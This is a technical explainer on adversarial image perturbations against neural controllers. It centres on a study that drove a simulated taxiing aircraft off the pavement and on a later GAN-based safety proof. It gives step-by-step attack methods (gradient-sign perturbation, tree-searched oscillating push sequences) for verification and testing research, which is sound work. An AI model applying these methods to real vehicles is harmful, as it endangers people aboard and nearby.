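# Adversarial examples in image-based control: how perturbed inputs cause neural controllers to fail

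## How a camera-driven controller works and what an adversarial image does to it

An image-based controller is a neural network that turns camera images into commands for a machine, such as a steering angle for a car, a rudder setting for an aircraft, or a joint movement for a robot arm. In some designs, a simple control law computes the command from the network's output. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input image that an attacker or tester has chosen to make the network's output wrong. Most of the early work concerned image classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that tiny changes, chosen to cause the most error, lead many kinds of classifier to give a wrong label with high confidence. Unlike a classifier's label, a controller's output moves a machine, which changes what the camera records next, so the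 damage from an altered image depends on physics as well as on the network.

### The closed loop

One equation holds the whole arrangement:

s(t+1) = f( s(t), C( P(s(t), e(t)) + δ(t) ) )

The formula reads from the inside out. The state s(t) is the short list of numbers that describes the machine at time step t. For a car, these might be its distance from the middle of the lane and its heading. The environment e(t) is everything else that affects the picture, such as lighting, weather and marks on the road. The camera P turns the two into an image. The perturbation δ(t) is an array of the same size as that image, added pixel by pixel, and it is zero when nobody interferes. The controller C maps the resulting image to a command. The plant f, the physical system under control, takes the current state and the command to the next state, and the cycle repeats. *Scalable Surrogate Verification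 of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) writes the loop the same way, without the δ term. A few lines of mechanics are often enough to describe f, but nobody has a comparable formula for P, and much of the research on these systems is an attempt to work around that gap.

Controllers come in two designs. An end-to-end controller maps pixels directly to a command. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) describes one installed in a full-size Volkswagen, a steering network with eight main layers trained on 292,000 pairs of images and steering commands. In the other design, a perception network estimates the state from the image, and a fixed control law turns the estimate into a command. In the aircraft-taxiing controller from *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress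 Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020), the law is a weighted sum of the estimated position and heading. Engineers can compare the intermediate estimate with other sensors, but the split alone offers little protection because the law turns a false estimate into a false command.

### Perturbation budgets and how attackers spend them

Any controller fails if an attacker can replace the whole image, so researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow. They usually measure the change with the maximum norm (L∞), the largest change to any single pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so an L1 budget allows a few very large changes if the rest of the image is unchanged.

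*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), a study of attacks on game-playing agents, uses comparable budgets for the three norms. For an image with n pixel values, a budget of ε in L∞ corresponds to ε√n in L2 and εn in L1. The agents took in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values. At ε = 0.001, an L∞ attacker may shift every value by a thousandth of the range from black to white, which is less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image. An L1 attacker with the matching budget may turn about 28 pixels from black to white. In the game Pong, the best use of an L1 budget was to draw a false ball.

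The standard way to find a damaging perturbation is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It runs as follows.

1. Choose a loss J, a number that grows as the output gets worse.
2. Hold the network's weights fixed and compute the gradient of J with respect to the pixels, that is, how fast J would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. One pass of backpropagation, the computation that also drives training, yields every value at once.
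3. Keep only the sign of each value: plus to brighten the pixel, minus to darken it.
4. Multiply by ε and add the result to the image.

In symbols, δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ). A classifier's loss J compares its output with the true label, but a controller in operation has no such label. Huang and colleagues therefore treated the network's highest-ranked action as correct and increased the loss against it. With a steering network, the attacker can use the steering command as J and push it left or right.

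For example, a linear controller with weights (2, −3, 1) might steer from a three-pixel image, turning right when its output is positive and left when it is negative. For the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), the output is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, so the controller steers right. An attacker who wants a left turn and can change each pixel by at most 0.1 moves each pixel against the sign of its weight, adding δ = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). The new image is (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) and the new output is 0.8 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −0.2, so the controller steers left. There are eight ways to raise or lower every pixel by 0.1, and only this one reverses the command.

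The shift of 0.6 equals the budget (0.1) times the average size of a weight (2) times the number of pixels (3). Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this product. If the budget per pixel stays the same, the shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The shift from random noise grows more slowly because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. With 10,000 equally weighted pixels, the worst-case shift is about 100 times the typical random one. Many deep networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly over short distances, so the method works on them as an approximation.

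Because the gradient changes as the image moves, one big step can miss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore repeated the method in small steps of size α, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping every pixel back to within ε of its original value:

x(k+1) = clip( x(k) + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x(k))) )

A close variant, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point inside the budget. On 50,000 photographs, the single-step method halved a classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets tested. The iterated form lowered accuracy further with finer changes, up to a budget of about 48 brightness levels out of 255. Kurakin and colleagues point out that neither method is guaranteed to fool the network, which still classifies some images correctly.

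Both methods need access to the network's weights, which researchers call white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only observe inputs and outputs. Such attackers commonly train a similar network, compute the perturbation on that one, and apply it to the target. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, these transferred perturbations were weaker than those computed on the target itself, and weaker still when the two agents were trained with different algorithms, but they still cut scores substantially in most of the games.

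### Three ways to a wrong image

The terms of the loop equation also correspond to different ways a controller can receive a misleading picture. The δ term represents changes to the digital image stream. An attacker with access to the vehicle's data path between the camera and the neural network can make these changes to every pixel of every frame.

An attacker outside the vehicle can only change e, by placing an object or a mark in the scene. The change must still cause an error after the effects of distance, viewing angle, lighting and the camera's own processing. Kurakin and colleagues gave early evidence that this is possible. They printed perturbed photographs on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone under ordinary indoor light, and found that a large fraction were still misclassified, even though they had not adjusted the perturbations for the camera.

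Even without an attacker, rain, low sun, skid marks and mud on the windshield alter images far more than a typical L∞ budget would allow. These changes are not chosen to cause the worst failure, but a controller in regular use encounters a great many of them.

### One wrong frame, and a run of small errors

A car can recover from one large steering error but leave its lane after several small ones in the same direction. In a simple example, the steering removes a fifth of the car's offset from the lane centre at each step, and the car leaves its lane at an offset of 0.6 metres. If one bad frame pushes the car 0.5 metres off centre and the following frames are clean, the offset shrinks to 0.4, 0.32 and then 0.26 metres, and after ten steps it is about 5 centimetres. If each frame instead pushes the car 0.2 metres to the same side, the offset grows from 0.2 to 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and then 0.67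 metres, so the car leaves its lane on the fifth frame. If these small errors alternate between left and right, the offset never exceeds 0.2 metres.

The direction and timing of a push matter as well as its size. Real vehicles carry heading and momentum from one step to the next, so the most damaging sequence of pushes may even begin with one the wrong way. Julian and colleagues found this when they steered a simulated aircraft off a taxiway.

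Tests on a physical car support this. Lambertenghi and colleagues first measured how far each of several dozen image distortions shifted the steering network's output on recorded footage, then injected the same distortions into the live camera feed while the car drove down a public street at 20 km/h. Simulated raindrops caused an average squared steering error of 0.80 on the recordings, yet the car completed its route at the highest intensity. A high-pass filter, which keeps edges and removes smooth shading, caused an error of only 0.10, but at its highest intensity the car collided after 96% of the route. A second driving system, built on laser scanning with separate perception and planning, showed the same mismatch between offline error and driving failure. One kind of noise left 96% of its detections intact on average but led to failure at every intensity, while randomly thinning the laser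 points removed about a quarter of the detections and never led to failure. The 119 on-vehicle tests were spread over dozens of distortions and several intensities, so any single comparison could be due to chance, but the pattern recurs too often for chance to explain all of it.

When *BadWAM* (2026) tested attacks on robot-control models, the accumulated shifts in the robot's actions were much larger in failed episodes than in successful ones. This also suggests that failure comes more from gradual drift than from one disastrous command.

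### Generative models of what a camera could return

A norm budget is mathematically convenient but describes real image changes poorly. A passing cloud changes nearly every pixel and so falls outside any small budget, while the budget allows fine speckle that real roads don't produce. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) made this criticism of earlier tests with pixel noise, which missed lighting conditions and skid marks. Nobody can write down the obvious alternative, which is the set of all images the camera could really return. Cai and colleagues give the example of "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead", which would have to include every make of car in every kind of weather.

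A generative input model is a learned substitute for the missing description. It produces images that a camera could return, often for a given state. Its extra inputs, called latent variables, represent whatever the state doesn't specify, such as the lighting. Three families of these models are relevant here.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks in competition. The generator G turns random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Training adjusts D to separate real images from generated ones and G to make that separation fail. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, fed an extra piece of information y to both networks, so that the contest becomes

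min over G, max over D:  E[log D(x|y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z|y)))]

where E denotes an average over the data or the random numbers. With y set to the state of a car or aircraft, the generator becomes a stand-in camera: the same position with different z gives different pictures from that position.

The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, pairs an encoder with a decoder. The encoder compresses an image x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over short codes z, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Training maximises

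E[log p(x|z)] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image. The second measures how far the codes are from a simple reference distribution p(z), usually a bell curve. Subtracting it keeps the codes close to p(z), so that a new code drawn from p(z) also decodes to a plausible image. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, attached such a decoder to a driving controller and analysed the pair as one network that takes codes as input instead of pixels.

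Diffusion models build an image gradually. In the formulation of *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), a forward process shrinks an image slightly and adds a little random noise at each step,

x(t) = √(1−β(t)) · x(t−1) + √β(t) · noise

with β(t) a small number fixed in advance, until no trace of the original remains. A neural network learns to undo the steps, and running it from pure noise produces a new image. The review *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) places this recipe behind the best current generators of images, audio and video. The price is many passes through a network for one picture. That matters little to someone who wants a convincing false image, and a great deal to someone who wants a proof, because the proof would have to cover every pass.

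Researchers in image-based control use these models to define which inputs count as plausible, to prove that a controller is safe on all of them, and to make realistic false images for an attack. In proofs, the model, called a perception surrogate, replaces the camera in the control loop. Any resulting guarantee covers only the images that the surrogate can produce, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge.

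### Proof, search and reachable sets

Verification means proving that a property holds for every input in a specified set, while falsification means searching for one input or trajectory that violates it. For a controller, the property usually concerns the reachable set, which contains every state the control loop can enter from given starting states under any allowed behavior of the environment. The system is safe over a given period if the reachable set for that period contains no unsafe states.

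Verification and falsification can both be shown on a chart of the car's distance from the lane centre over time, with a red line at 0.6 metres. The car from the earlier example starts within 0.1 metres of the centre, and an analysis of its network has shown that no permitted image can push it more than 0.05 metres per step. A vertical bar at each step covers every position the car could occupy. The bars reach 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.154 metres, and level off at 0.25. Because they can never touch the red line, this verifies that the car stays within 0.6 metres of the centre. If the permitted push is 0.2 metres, the bars grow past the line, and a tester can falsify that claim by drawing a single path that crosses it after five pushes to the same side.

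With more than one state variable and a neural network in the loop, the true reachable set has curved edges that are hard to compute. Software encloses the set in simple shapes such as boxes, which must contain all of it for the proof to be valid and so are usually too large. The excess carries over into the next step and grows. Cai and colleagues give an example where the true set after two steps would fit inside three cells of a grid, but an older method marks all nine as reachable. A box may therefore touch the red line because the danger is real or only because the box is too large.

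One remedy is to work backwards as well, by computing which states could lead to the unsafe set and checking whether the forward boxes overlap them. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, combine both directions with a search for failures and sort small regions of starting states into three groups. A region is falsified if even one simulated trajectory from it ends in an unsafe state, verified if the enclosing sets stay clear of unsafe states throughout, and unresolved if the search finds no failure but the proof also fails.

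## An aircraft steered off a taxiway by small pixel changes

In a March 2020 study, Julian and colleagues looked for the smallest changes to a camera's images that would drive a taxiing aircraft off the pavement. They worked in simulation with a network so small that they could compute the worst perturbation of each image instead of estimating it from gradients. The harder problem was determining how errors add up over half a minute of taxiing.

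### The aircraft and its controller

The aircraft is a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second in X-Plane 11, a commercial flight simulator. The controller receives one picture per second from a camera on the right wing, so the aircraft travels 5 metres between commands. Software reduces each picture to 8 rows of 16 grey pixels, giving the network 128 pixel values. *VeriX* (2022), an analysis of which pixels such networks rely on, describes similar processing for a larger taxiing network. There, software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, then shrinks the remaining strip of pavement.

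The network has 32 rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. It estimates the aircraft's distance d from the centreline, in metres, and its heading θ relative to the centreline, in degrees. A fixed control law then sets the rudder:

r = 0.015d + 0.008θ

An aircraft 2 metres off the centreline and pointing straight ahead gets a rudder command of 0.03, which turns it back towards the line. As it turns, its heading θ takes the opposite sign to its distance d, which reduces the rudder command before the aircraft reaches the line. One degree of heading changes the command as much as 0.53 metres of distance.

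Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations without perturbations, and the aircraft ended near the centreline in every one. Even if the starting points were a fair random sample, 400 runs without a failure would not rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of up to about 0.75%, or one run in 133.

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found a similarly rare failure. They studied the same type of aircraft in the same simulator, with a different network and steering law. From certain starting positions, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the edge, although nobody had altered the image. The aircraft taxied normally when they covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see. A random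 search needed 145 runs on average to find this failure once.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports similar failures in a network that Boeing supplied. In the simulator, the aircraft left the centreline under ordinary conditions, and sometimes left the runway. Retraining removed several of these failures.

### The worst image for a single frame

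To find the worst perturbation, Julian and colleagues used Marabou, a program that proves statements about neural networks. The user supplies a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the output. Marabou either returns an input that meets the condition or proves that none exists. For the aircraft, the condition is that the rudder command differs from the clean one by more than a given amount, while each pixel may change by at most δ. (Julian and colleagues write δ for the budget itself, where Goodfellow and colleagues write ε.)

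*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) explains how the program works. Each ReLU is either on, with its output equal to its input, or off, with an output of zero. Once every ReLU's setting is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can determine whether all the constraints can be met together. The 32 ReLUs have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of settings, but Marabou can usually skip most of them. It first calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each ReLU could receive. If that range is entirely positive or entirely negative, only one setting is possible. Marabou then tries both settings of the remaining ReLUs, one ReLU at a time, and abandons any branch whose constraints contradict each other.

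Each query returns only yes or no, so finding the largest possible shift takes a series of queries with different thresholds. Julian and colleagues ran ten at once and accepted a tolerance of 0.003 in the rudder command, which under the control law corresponds to an error of 0.2 metres in the estimated distance. The result proves, to within this tolerance, that no permitted perturbation moves the rudder further on that frame, which the fast gradient sign method cannot guarantee.

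A network of 32 ReLUs is tiny by current standards. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 entrants in an annual contest for verification programs, and Marabou is not among them. The contest's benchmarks include a 16-layer image classifier and a vision transformer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, does the layer-by-layer bounding on graphics processors. A repeat of the taxiing study could therefore probably use a more realistic network.

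A proof about one image does not cover what happens once the aircraft has moved. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) ran 100 queries on each of two small taxiing networks, with every query about the network's distance estimate for a single image. Even good answers to all of them would not have shown whether small errors could add up and take the aircraft off the taxiway.

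Marabou's result makes the search over time much smaller. The aircraft responds only to the rudder, so two perturbations that produce the same command have the same effect. Because the network's output changes continuously with the pixels, the attacker can produce any command between the lowest and highest that Marabou finds for a given budget. The attacker can therefore choose one signed number every second, for how far to push the rudder command and in which direction, instead of 128 pixel values.

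Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, divide the attack in the same way for a simulated car. A learned attacker picks a target acceleration for the car, and a gradient method then searches for a perturbation that produces it. Their network takes in speeds and positions instead of images, and the gradient method is not guaranteed to find the largest shift.

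### Searching for the likeliest failure

Julian and colleagues chose the sequence of pushes using adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in full and applies it to aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Lee and colleagues argue that finding any failure at all is too easy, since an oncoming car can always swerve across at the last moment and cause a crash that no controller could avoid. The method therefore uses a probability model to direct the search towards more likely failures.

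The method treats the search as a game for a learning program, which picks a disturbance x at each step and receives a reward:

- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in failure;
- −m if the run ends without a failure, where m measures how far it was from one;
- log p(x|s) at every other step, where p(x|s) is the probability density of the disturbance x in state s.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure sequence with the highest total is the most probable one. R_E must be much higher than −m, or the program would score highest by leaving the aircraft alone. The miss distance m also guides the program before it has found any failure, because a run that ends 1 metre short of the edge scores better than one that ends 6 metres short.

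Julian and colleagues gave the attacker two, four or six choices per frame. With two choices, the attacker always applies the largest allowed perturbation and chooses only its direction. The larger sets add weaker perturbations. Over 26 frames, two choices allow about 67 million sequences and six allow about 1.7 × 10²⁰, far too many to simulate one by one. Monte Carlo tree search samples them selectively by repeating four steps.

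1. Start from the initial state and follow the branches of a tree of sequences already tried. At each state, take the choice x with the highest value of Q(s,x) + c·√(log N(s) / N(s,x)). Here Q is the average total reward that followed this choice in earlier runs, N(s) counts the visits to the state, and N(s,x) counts how often the search made this choice there. The second term favours choices that the search has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly.
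2. On reaching a state outside the tree, add it.
3. Finish the run with random choices, a stage called a rollout.
4. Use the total reward to update Q along the whole path.

To save time, Julian and colleagues computed a set of rollouts in advance and estimated new ones by interpolating between them.

They also tried deep Q-learning, in which a second neural network learns from many simulated runs to predict Q for any state. The attacker then makes the choice with the highest predicted Q. Unlike tree search, which plans from one starting position, the trained network can attack from any position. Deep Q-learning took 24 to 36 hours on a desktop computer, compared with one to six hours for tree search, and did worse than tree search when there were few choices per frame.

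### How small a change was enough

The outcome depends sharply on the budget. These are the tree-search results with the smallest and largest budgets:

| Largest change to any pixel | In brightness levels out of 255 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.1 | no failure found |
| 0.027 | 6.9 | no failure found |
| 0.028 | 7.1 | off the taxiway in 26 steps (130 metres of travel) |
| 0.04 | 10.2 | off the taxiway in 11 steps (55 metres of travel) |

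Random perturbations of similar size moved the aircraft much less. When Julian and colleagues replaced the verifier with 5,000 random perturbations per frame at a budget of 0.035, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline. Much of the difference arises because the effects of random pixel changes partly cancel out, as Goodfellow and colleagues described. In a linear network with 128 equally weighted pixels, the best of 5,000 random patterns would typically achieve only about a third of the worst-case shift, even if every pixel changed by the full amount. This controller could therefore have passed a random-noise test at a budget well above the one at which worst-case perturbations make it fail.

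With pixel changes of 0.04, the attacker can steer the aircraft off the left side of the taxiway by pushing it in the same direction on every frame. At 0.035 that no longer works, but tree search found a sequence that turns the aircraft right first and then sharply left, across the centreline and off the left side. With six choices per frame, it found a longer sequence in which the aircraft swings back and forth across the centreline, further each time, until it leaves the pavement.

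### Why swinging works when a steady push fails

The control law explains the difference. The following example is not from the study. Suppose the edge of the taxiway lies 10 metres from the centreline, and the perturbed network always places the aircraft b = 4 metres too far to the right. The rudder command is then

r = 0.015(d + b) + 0.008θ

which is zero when θ = 0 and d = −b. The controller steers left until the estimated distance is zero, and by then the aircraft is 4 metres left of the centreline, pointing straight ahead. A constant error of b moves the resting point by b and no further, however long the attacker keeps it up.

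The aircraft may overshoot the resting point before it settles. Suppose each swing overshoots by half the aircraft's starting distance from that point. With the resting point 4 metres left of the centreline, an aircraft starting on the centreline overshoots by 2 metres and reaches 6 metres left. If the attacker leaves the error unchanged, the aircraft drifts back to 4 metres left. If the attacker reverses the error at the far end of the swing, the resting point moves to 4 metres right, which is 10 metres away. The aircraft then overshoots by 5 metres and reaches 9 metres right. After one more reversal, the resting point is 13 metres away, so the aircraft overshoots by 6.5 metres and reaches 10.5 metres left, past the edge of the taxiway.

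The estimate is off by 4 metres at every moment in both versions, and only the timing differs. The attacker needs this timing because the controller keeps steering the aircraft back to a resting point. A machine that tends to drift away by itself can fail under a constant error. The sequence is less regular in the simulator than in the example because the largest error the attacker can cause depends on what the camera sees.

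An attacker that maximises the immediate error on every frame would miss this sequence, because the first move to the right looks like a mistake. Fan and colleagues make the same criticism of attacks that plan only one step at a time against driving agents, since a small change in acceleration often has effects that appear only later.

*AD²* (2026) offers some evidence from simulated cars driven by camera images. With one of its three attacks, perturbing frames more frequently always made the driving worse. With the other two, the driving was sometimes worse when the attacked frames were further apart. The paper attributes this to how timing and surroundings interact, but chance differences between runs could also explain part of it.

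### Dark edge lines and gaps in the centreline

People can make out very little in a perturbed image of 8 by 16 pixels, so Julian and colleagues constructed full-size pictures that would shrink to the perturbed ones. Many full-size pictures shrink to the same small image, and the researchers chose the simple solution of adjusting the brightness of the original pixels. In the resulting pictures, the taxiway's edge lines are so dark that they are hard to see. This suggests that the network depends on the edge lines, although a different way of filling in the missing detail could have produced different pictures.

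The attack's success also depends on where the aircraft crosses the taxiway's dashed centreline. In the two-choice attack at 0.035, the aircraft crosses in a gap between dashes, 14 to 15 seconds into the run, and the perturbations affect those frames much more than earlier ones. When Julian and colleagues ran the same attack from other points along the taxiway, the aircraft reached the edge if it crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway if it crossed elsewhere.

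The two observations are consistent if the edge lines matter most when the centreline is out of view. *VeriX* offers some support for this. Its taxiing network, which takes 27-by-54-pixel images, relied mainly on the centreline but also picked up a more distant line.

A weak spot of this kind is more useful to an engineer than the number 0.028 because it shows where to collect more training images. Julian and colleagues also suggest adding a second camera on the left wing. A later finding by Chakraborty and Bansal gives a reason for the second camera. In their own version of the system, the controller failed from more starting positions to the right of the centreline, where the right-wing camera sees less of the runway.

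### What "likely" means here

Adaptive stress testing is meant to find the most likely failure, so its results depend on what the tester assumes about disturbances. The log-likelihoods that Julian and colleagues report fit a simple rule. The rule and the arithmetic that follows are a reconstruction from those numbers. Each frame contributes

−0.919 − δ²/(2σ²), with σ = 0.01

This is the logarithm of the standard bell curve at δ/σ, and the constant 0.919 is half the logarithm of 2π. A frame with a budget of 0.028 is 2.8 standard deviations from zero and scores −0.919 − 3.92 = −4.839, so 26 such frames total −125.8. A frame with a budget of 0.04 is four standard deviations from zero and scores −8.919, so 11 such frames total −98.1. The stronger but shorter attack has the higher total, so it counts as more likely.

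Half of the difference between the two totals comes from the constant, which penalises a sequence for lasting longer. Without it the totals are −101.9 and −88.0, in the same order. A different σ would also leave the order unchanged, but some changes in the shape of the curve would reverse it. If the penalty grew with the cube of δ instead of its square, the longer and fainter attack would have the higher total. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a disturbance model can come from expert judgement or from data. Confirming that a bell curve with σ = 0.01 fits this camera would require measuring how its images vary.

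The score also measures only the size of the push, as one number per frame, and not the pattern of 128 pixels that produces it. If the pixels varied independently, the chance of all 128 moving in the required direction on a single frame would be one in 2¹²⁸ (about one in 3 × 10³⁸), so independent sensor noise will in practice never produce this attack. The score is useful for ranking deliberate attacks by how much distortion they need, but it does not estimate how often the aircraft would leave the taxiway.

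*SAVER* (2024) tests random Gaussian noise on every pixel instead of changes chosen by an attacker. The simulated aircraft starts 5 metres off the centreline, with its heading 10 degrees off, and taxis for 100 metres. With this noise, the controller had less than a 90% chance of bringing the aircraft within 1 metre of the centreline. This failure could happen without an attacker if real cameras had such noise. It is much milder than leaving the taxiway, though, because an aircraft slightly more than 1 metre off the centreline is still safely on the pavement.

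The formula also treats frames as independent, so it counts darkening the edge lines for 26 seconds as 26 separate improbable events. On a real taxiway, worn paint or a long shadow would darken them for the whole stretch, as a single event. The formula may therefore greatly underestimate the probability of the lasting changes that an aircraft is most likely to meet, including the skid marks and puddles that Julian and colleagues name as subjects for later work.

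### Why the aircraft may not be safe below 0.028

The table shows that the aircraft can fail at 0.028, but it does not establish that the aircraft is safe at 0.027. Anyone with the same simulator and network can replay the failing sequence found at 0.028. The search found no failure at 0.027, though Lee and colleagues point out that a search of this kind generally cannot prove that none exists.

The tree search used a single starting position. Since the same attack succeeded or failed depending on whether the aircraft met a gap in the centreline, it might succeed with a smaller budget if the aircraft started a few metres further on. The attacker could also choose from only a few strengths of push.

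The results show that the search overlooked better sequences. With deep Q-learning at 0.035, it found a failure in 28 steps with a score of −197.2 when it had two choices per frame, but one in 39 steps with a score of −252.9 when it had four. The larger set includes both full-strength pushes from the smaller one, so its best sequence must score at least −197.2. Tree search also found longer, lower-scoring failures when it had more choices. Both methods could therefore miss any failures that exist at 0.027.

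Adaptive stress testing also tends to settle on one kind of failure. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, using several simulated machines, none of them steered by camera images. For a lunar lander, 91% of the runs that adaptive stress testing generated ended in failure, but those failures covered only about 3% of the varied failures that the researchers had collected from two billion random simulations. Their own method, which trains a diffusion model to generate disturbances, made the lander fail in 67% of runs but covered 88% of the collected failures. An engineer who fixed only the controller's weakness at the gap between the dashes might therefore miss other ways the aircraft could leave the taxiway.

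A proof of safety at 0.027 would have to cover every starting position, every permitted perturbation and every image the camera could return along the way. Marabou can check the permitted perturbations of one image at a time. But the simulator produces images only for requested positions, and there are infinitely many positions, so it can't produce an image for each one. Katz and colleagues later avoided this problem by replacing the camera with a generative model.

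## The same taxiing network tested with a generative model in place of the camera

In May 2021, Katz and colleagues published a safety proof for the perception network that had failed the stress test a year earlier. They used a generative model to define the permitted images because nobody can list every image that looks like a runway. A small limit on how much each pixel could change would have excluded skid marks and changes in lighting, which can alter some pixels far more.

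Which of these changes reach the network depends on how software shrinks the picture. Julian and colleagues divided it into 128 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, averaged only the 16 brightest pixels in each square, and shifted all 128 values so that their mean was 0.5. The shift cancels an even brightening of the whole scene. A dark skid mark on bare pavement also has little effect if it leaves a few dozen pixels of the square uncovered. A skid mark across a painted line has more effect because it hides the brightest pixels in the square. Paint is usually dozens of brightness levels lighter than pavement, and changes of about seven levels (0.028) were enough to drive the aircraft off in the stress test.

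### Two equations for the aircraft

In the stress test, the flight simulator worked out how the aircraft moved. A proof needs formulas, so Katz and colleagues described the motion with two equations:

p(k+1) = p(k) + v · Δt · sin θ(k)

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + (v/L) · Δt · tan φ(k)

Here p is the aircraft's distance from the centreline, which Julian and colleagues call d, and θ is its heading relative to the centreline. The speed v is 5 metres per second, the distance L between the front and rear wheels is 5 metres, and each step Δt lasts 0.05 seconds. The steering angle φ follows the law

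φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂

where p̂ and θ̂ are the network's estimates in metres and degrees, and φ is in degrees. The controller computes a new φ once a second and holds it for 20 steps.

Because v/L equals one per second, a small steering angle held for a second turns the aircraft by about the same angle. An aircraft 2 metres off the centreline and parallel to it gets a steering angle of −1.48°. One second later its heading is about −1.48°, and it has moved 6 centimetres back towards the line.

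These equations describe a very steady aircraft. If it starts 10 metres off the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and gets perfect estimates, it is about a quarter of a metre off after 16 seconds and then overshoots the line by less than 2 centimetres. This calculation is not in the study.

### Putting a generator in the camera's place

Katz and colleagues built their proof as follows.

1. Collect 10,000 images from the flight simulator, each labelled with the aircraft's position and heading, and shrink them to 8 by 16 grey pixels.
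2. Train a conditional GAN on them. Its generator takes the position, the heading and two latent variables, and returns an image. The latent variables represent whatever the state leaves open, such as how far along the runway the aircraft is, which determines where the dashes of the centreline appear.
3. Train a smaller network to reproduce the generator's images, a step called distillation. The smaller network has four layers of 256 ReLUs.
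4. Feed the smaller network's 128 pixel values directly into the perception network, and feed the resulting estimates into the steering law. The result is a single network with four inputs (p, θ and the two latent variables) and one output, φ.
5. Divide the possible states into a grid of 128 by 128, or 16,384, rectangular cells.
6. For each cell, compute a lower and an upper bound on φ that hold for every state in the cell and every permitted value of the latent variables.
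7. Put these bounds into the plant equations to get a box that contains every possible next state. Mark each cell that the box touches, then repeat from the marked cells.

Joining the generator to the controller makes the proof feasible. Verification programs often tighten their bounds by splitting the range of each input and examining the pieces separately. Halving each range gives 16 pieces for four inputs but 2¹²⁸ for 128 pixels. In the joined network the pixels are only intermediate values, so the program never has to split their ranges.

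Distillation makes the bounds easier to compute and barely reduces accuracy. The original generator has 2.76 million adjustable weights, and the distilled one has 232,000. Akinwande and colleagues compared both with about 1,000 simulator images and found nearly the same average error, 0.041 on the scale from 0 to 1. The comparison slightly favours the distilled network, because they trained it using a GAN that had already been trained on those images, but had to retrain the original without them.

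### What the proof guarantees

Katz and colleagues proved two properties of the joined system. The first is that the aircraft stays on the runway, within 10 metres of the centreline. The starting cells for which this holds can be found by following the map from each cell to its possible successors in reverse. Any cell that might lead off the runway is marked potentially unsafe, then any cell that might lead to one of those, until no more can be added. The remaining cells are safe.

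The second property is that the controller brings the aircraft back towards the middle of the runway. Starting from every position on the runway and every heading within 10 degrees of straight, the reachable set shrinks and settles near the centreline within 20 seconds. Every cell in the settled set leads only to cells in the same set, so the result holds for a taxi run of any length.

The proof was inconclusive for some cells near the edges of the runway. A few of these starting states are certainly unsafe, because an aircraft at the very edge and pointing outward crosses it before steering can take effect. In other cells, the controller may be safe and the computed boxes too large to show it. The method doesn't distinguish between the two cases because it doesn't search for actual failures.

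The proof covers whole ranges of starting states, whereas the stress test's tree search began from a single position. The proof also allows the latent variables to take any permitted values at each new command. If the generator can draw a gap between centreline dashes, the proof includes an aircraft that meets a gap every second, which no real runway would produce.

The weak point is the range of values allowed for the latent variables. Katz and colleagues kept each one between −0.8 and 0.8 because some generated images contained visible artefacts. This limit excludes unrealistic images that might have caused the proof to fail without causing a failure on a runway. It could also exclude realistic images, because those outside the range are not necessarily faulty. Akinwande and colleagues note that a GAN's latent variables have no direct physical meaning, so an engineer cannot translate a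 limit of 0.8 into a range of lighting conditions or positions.

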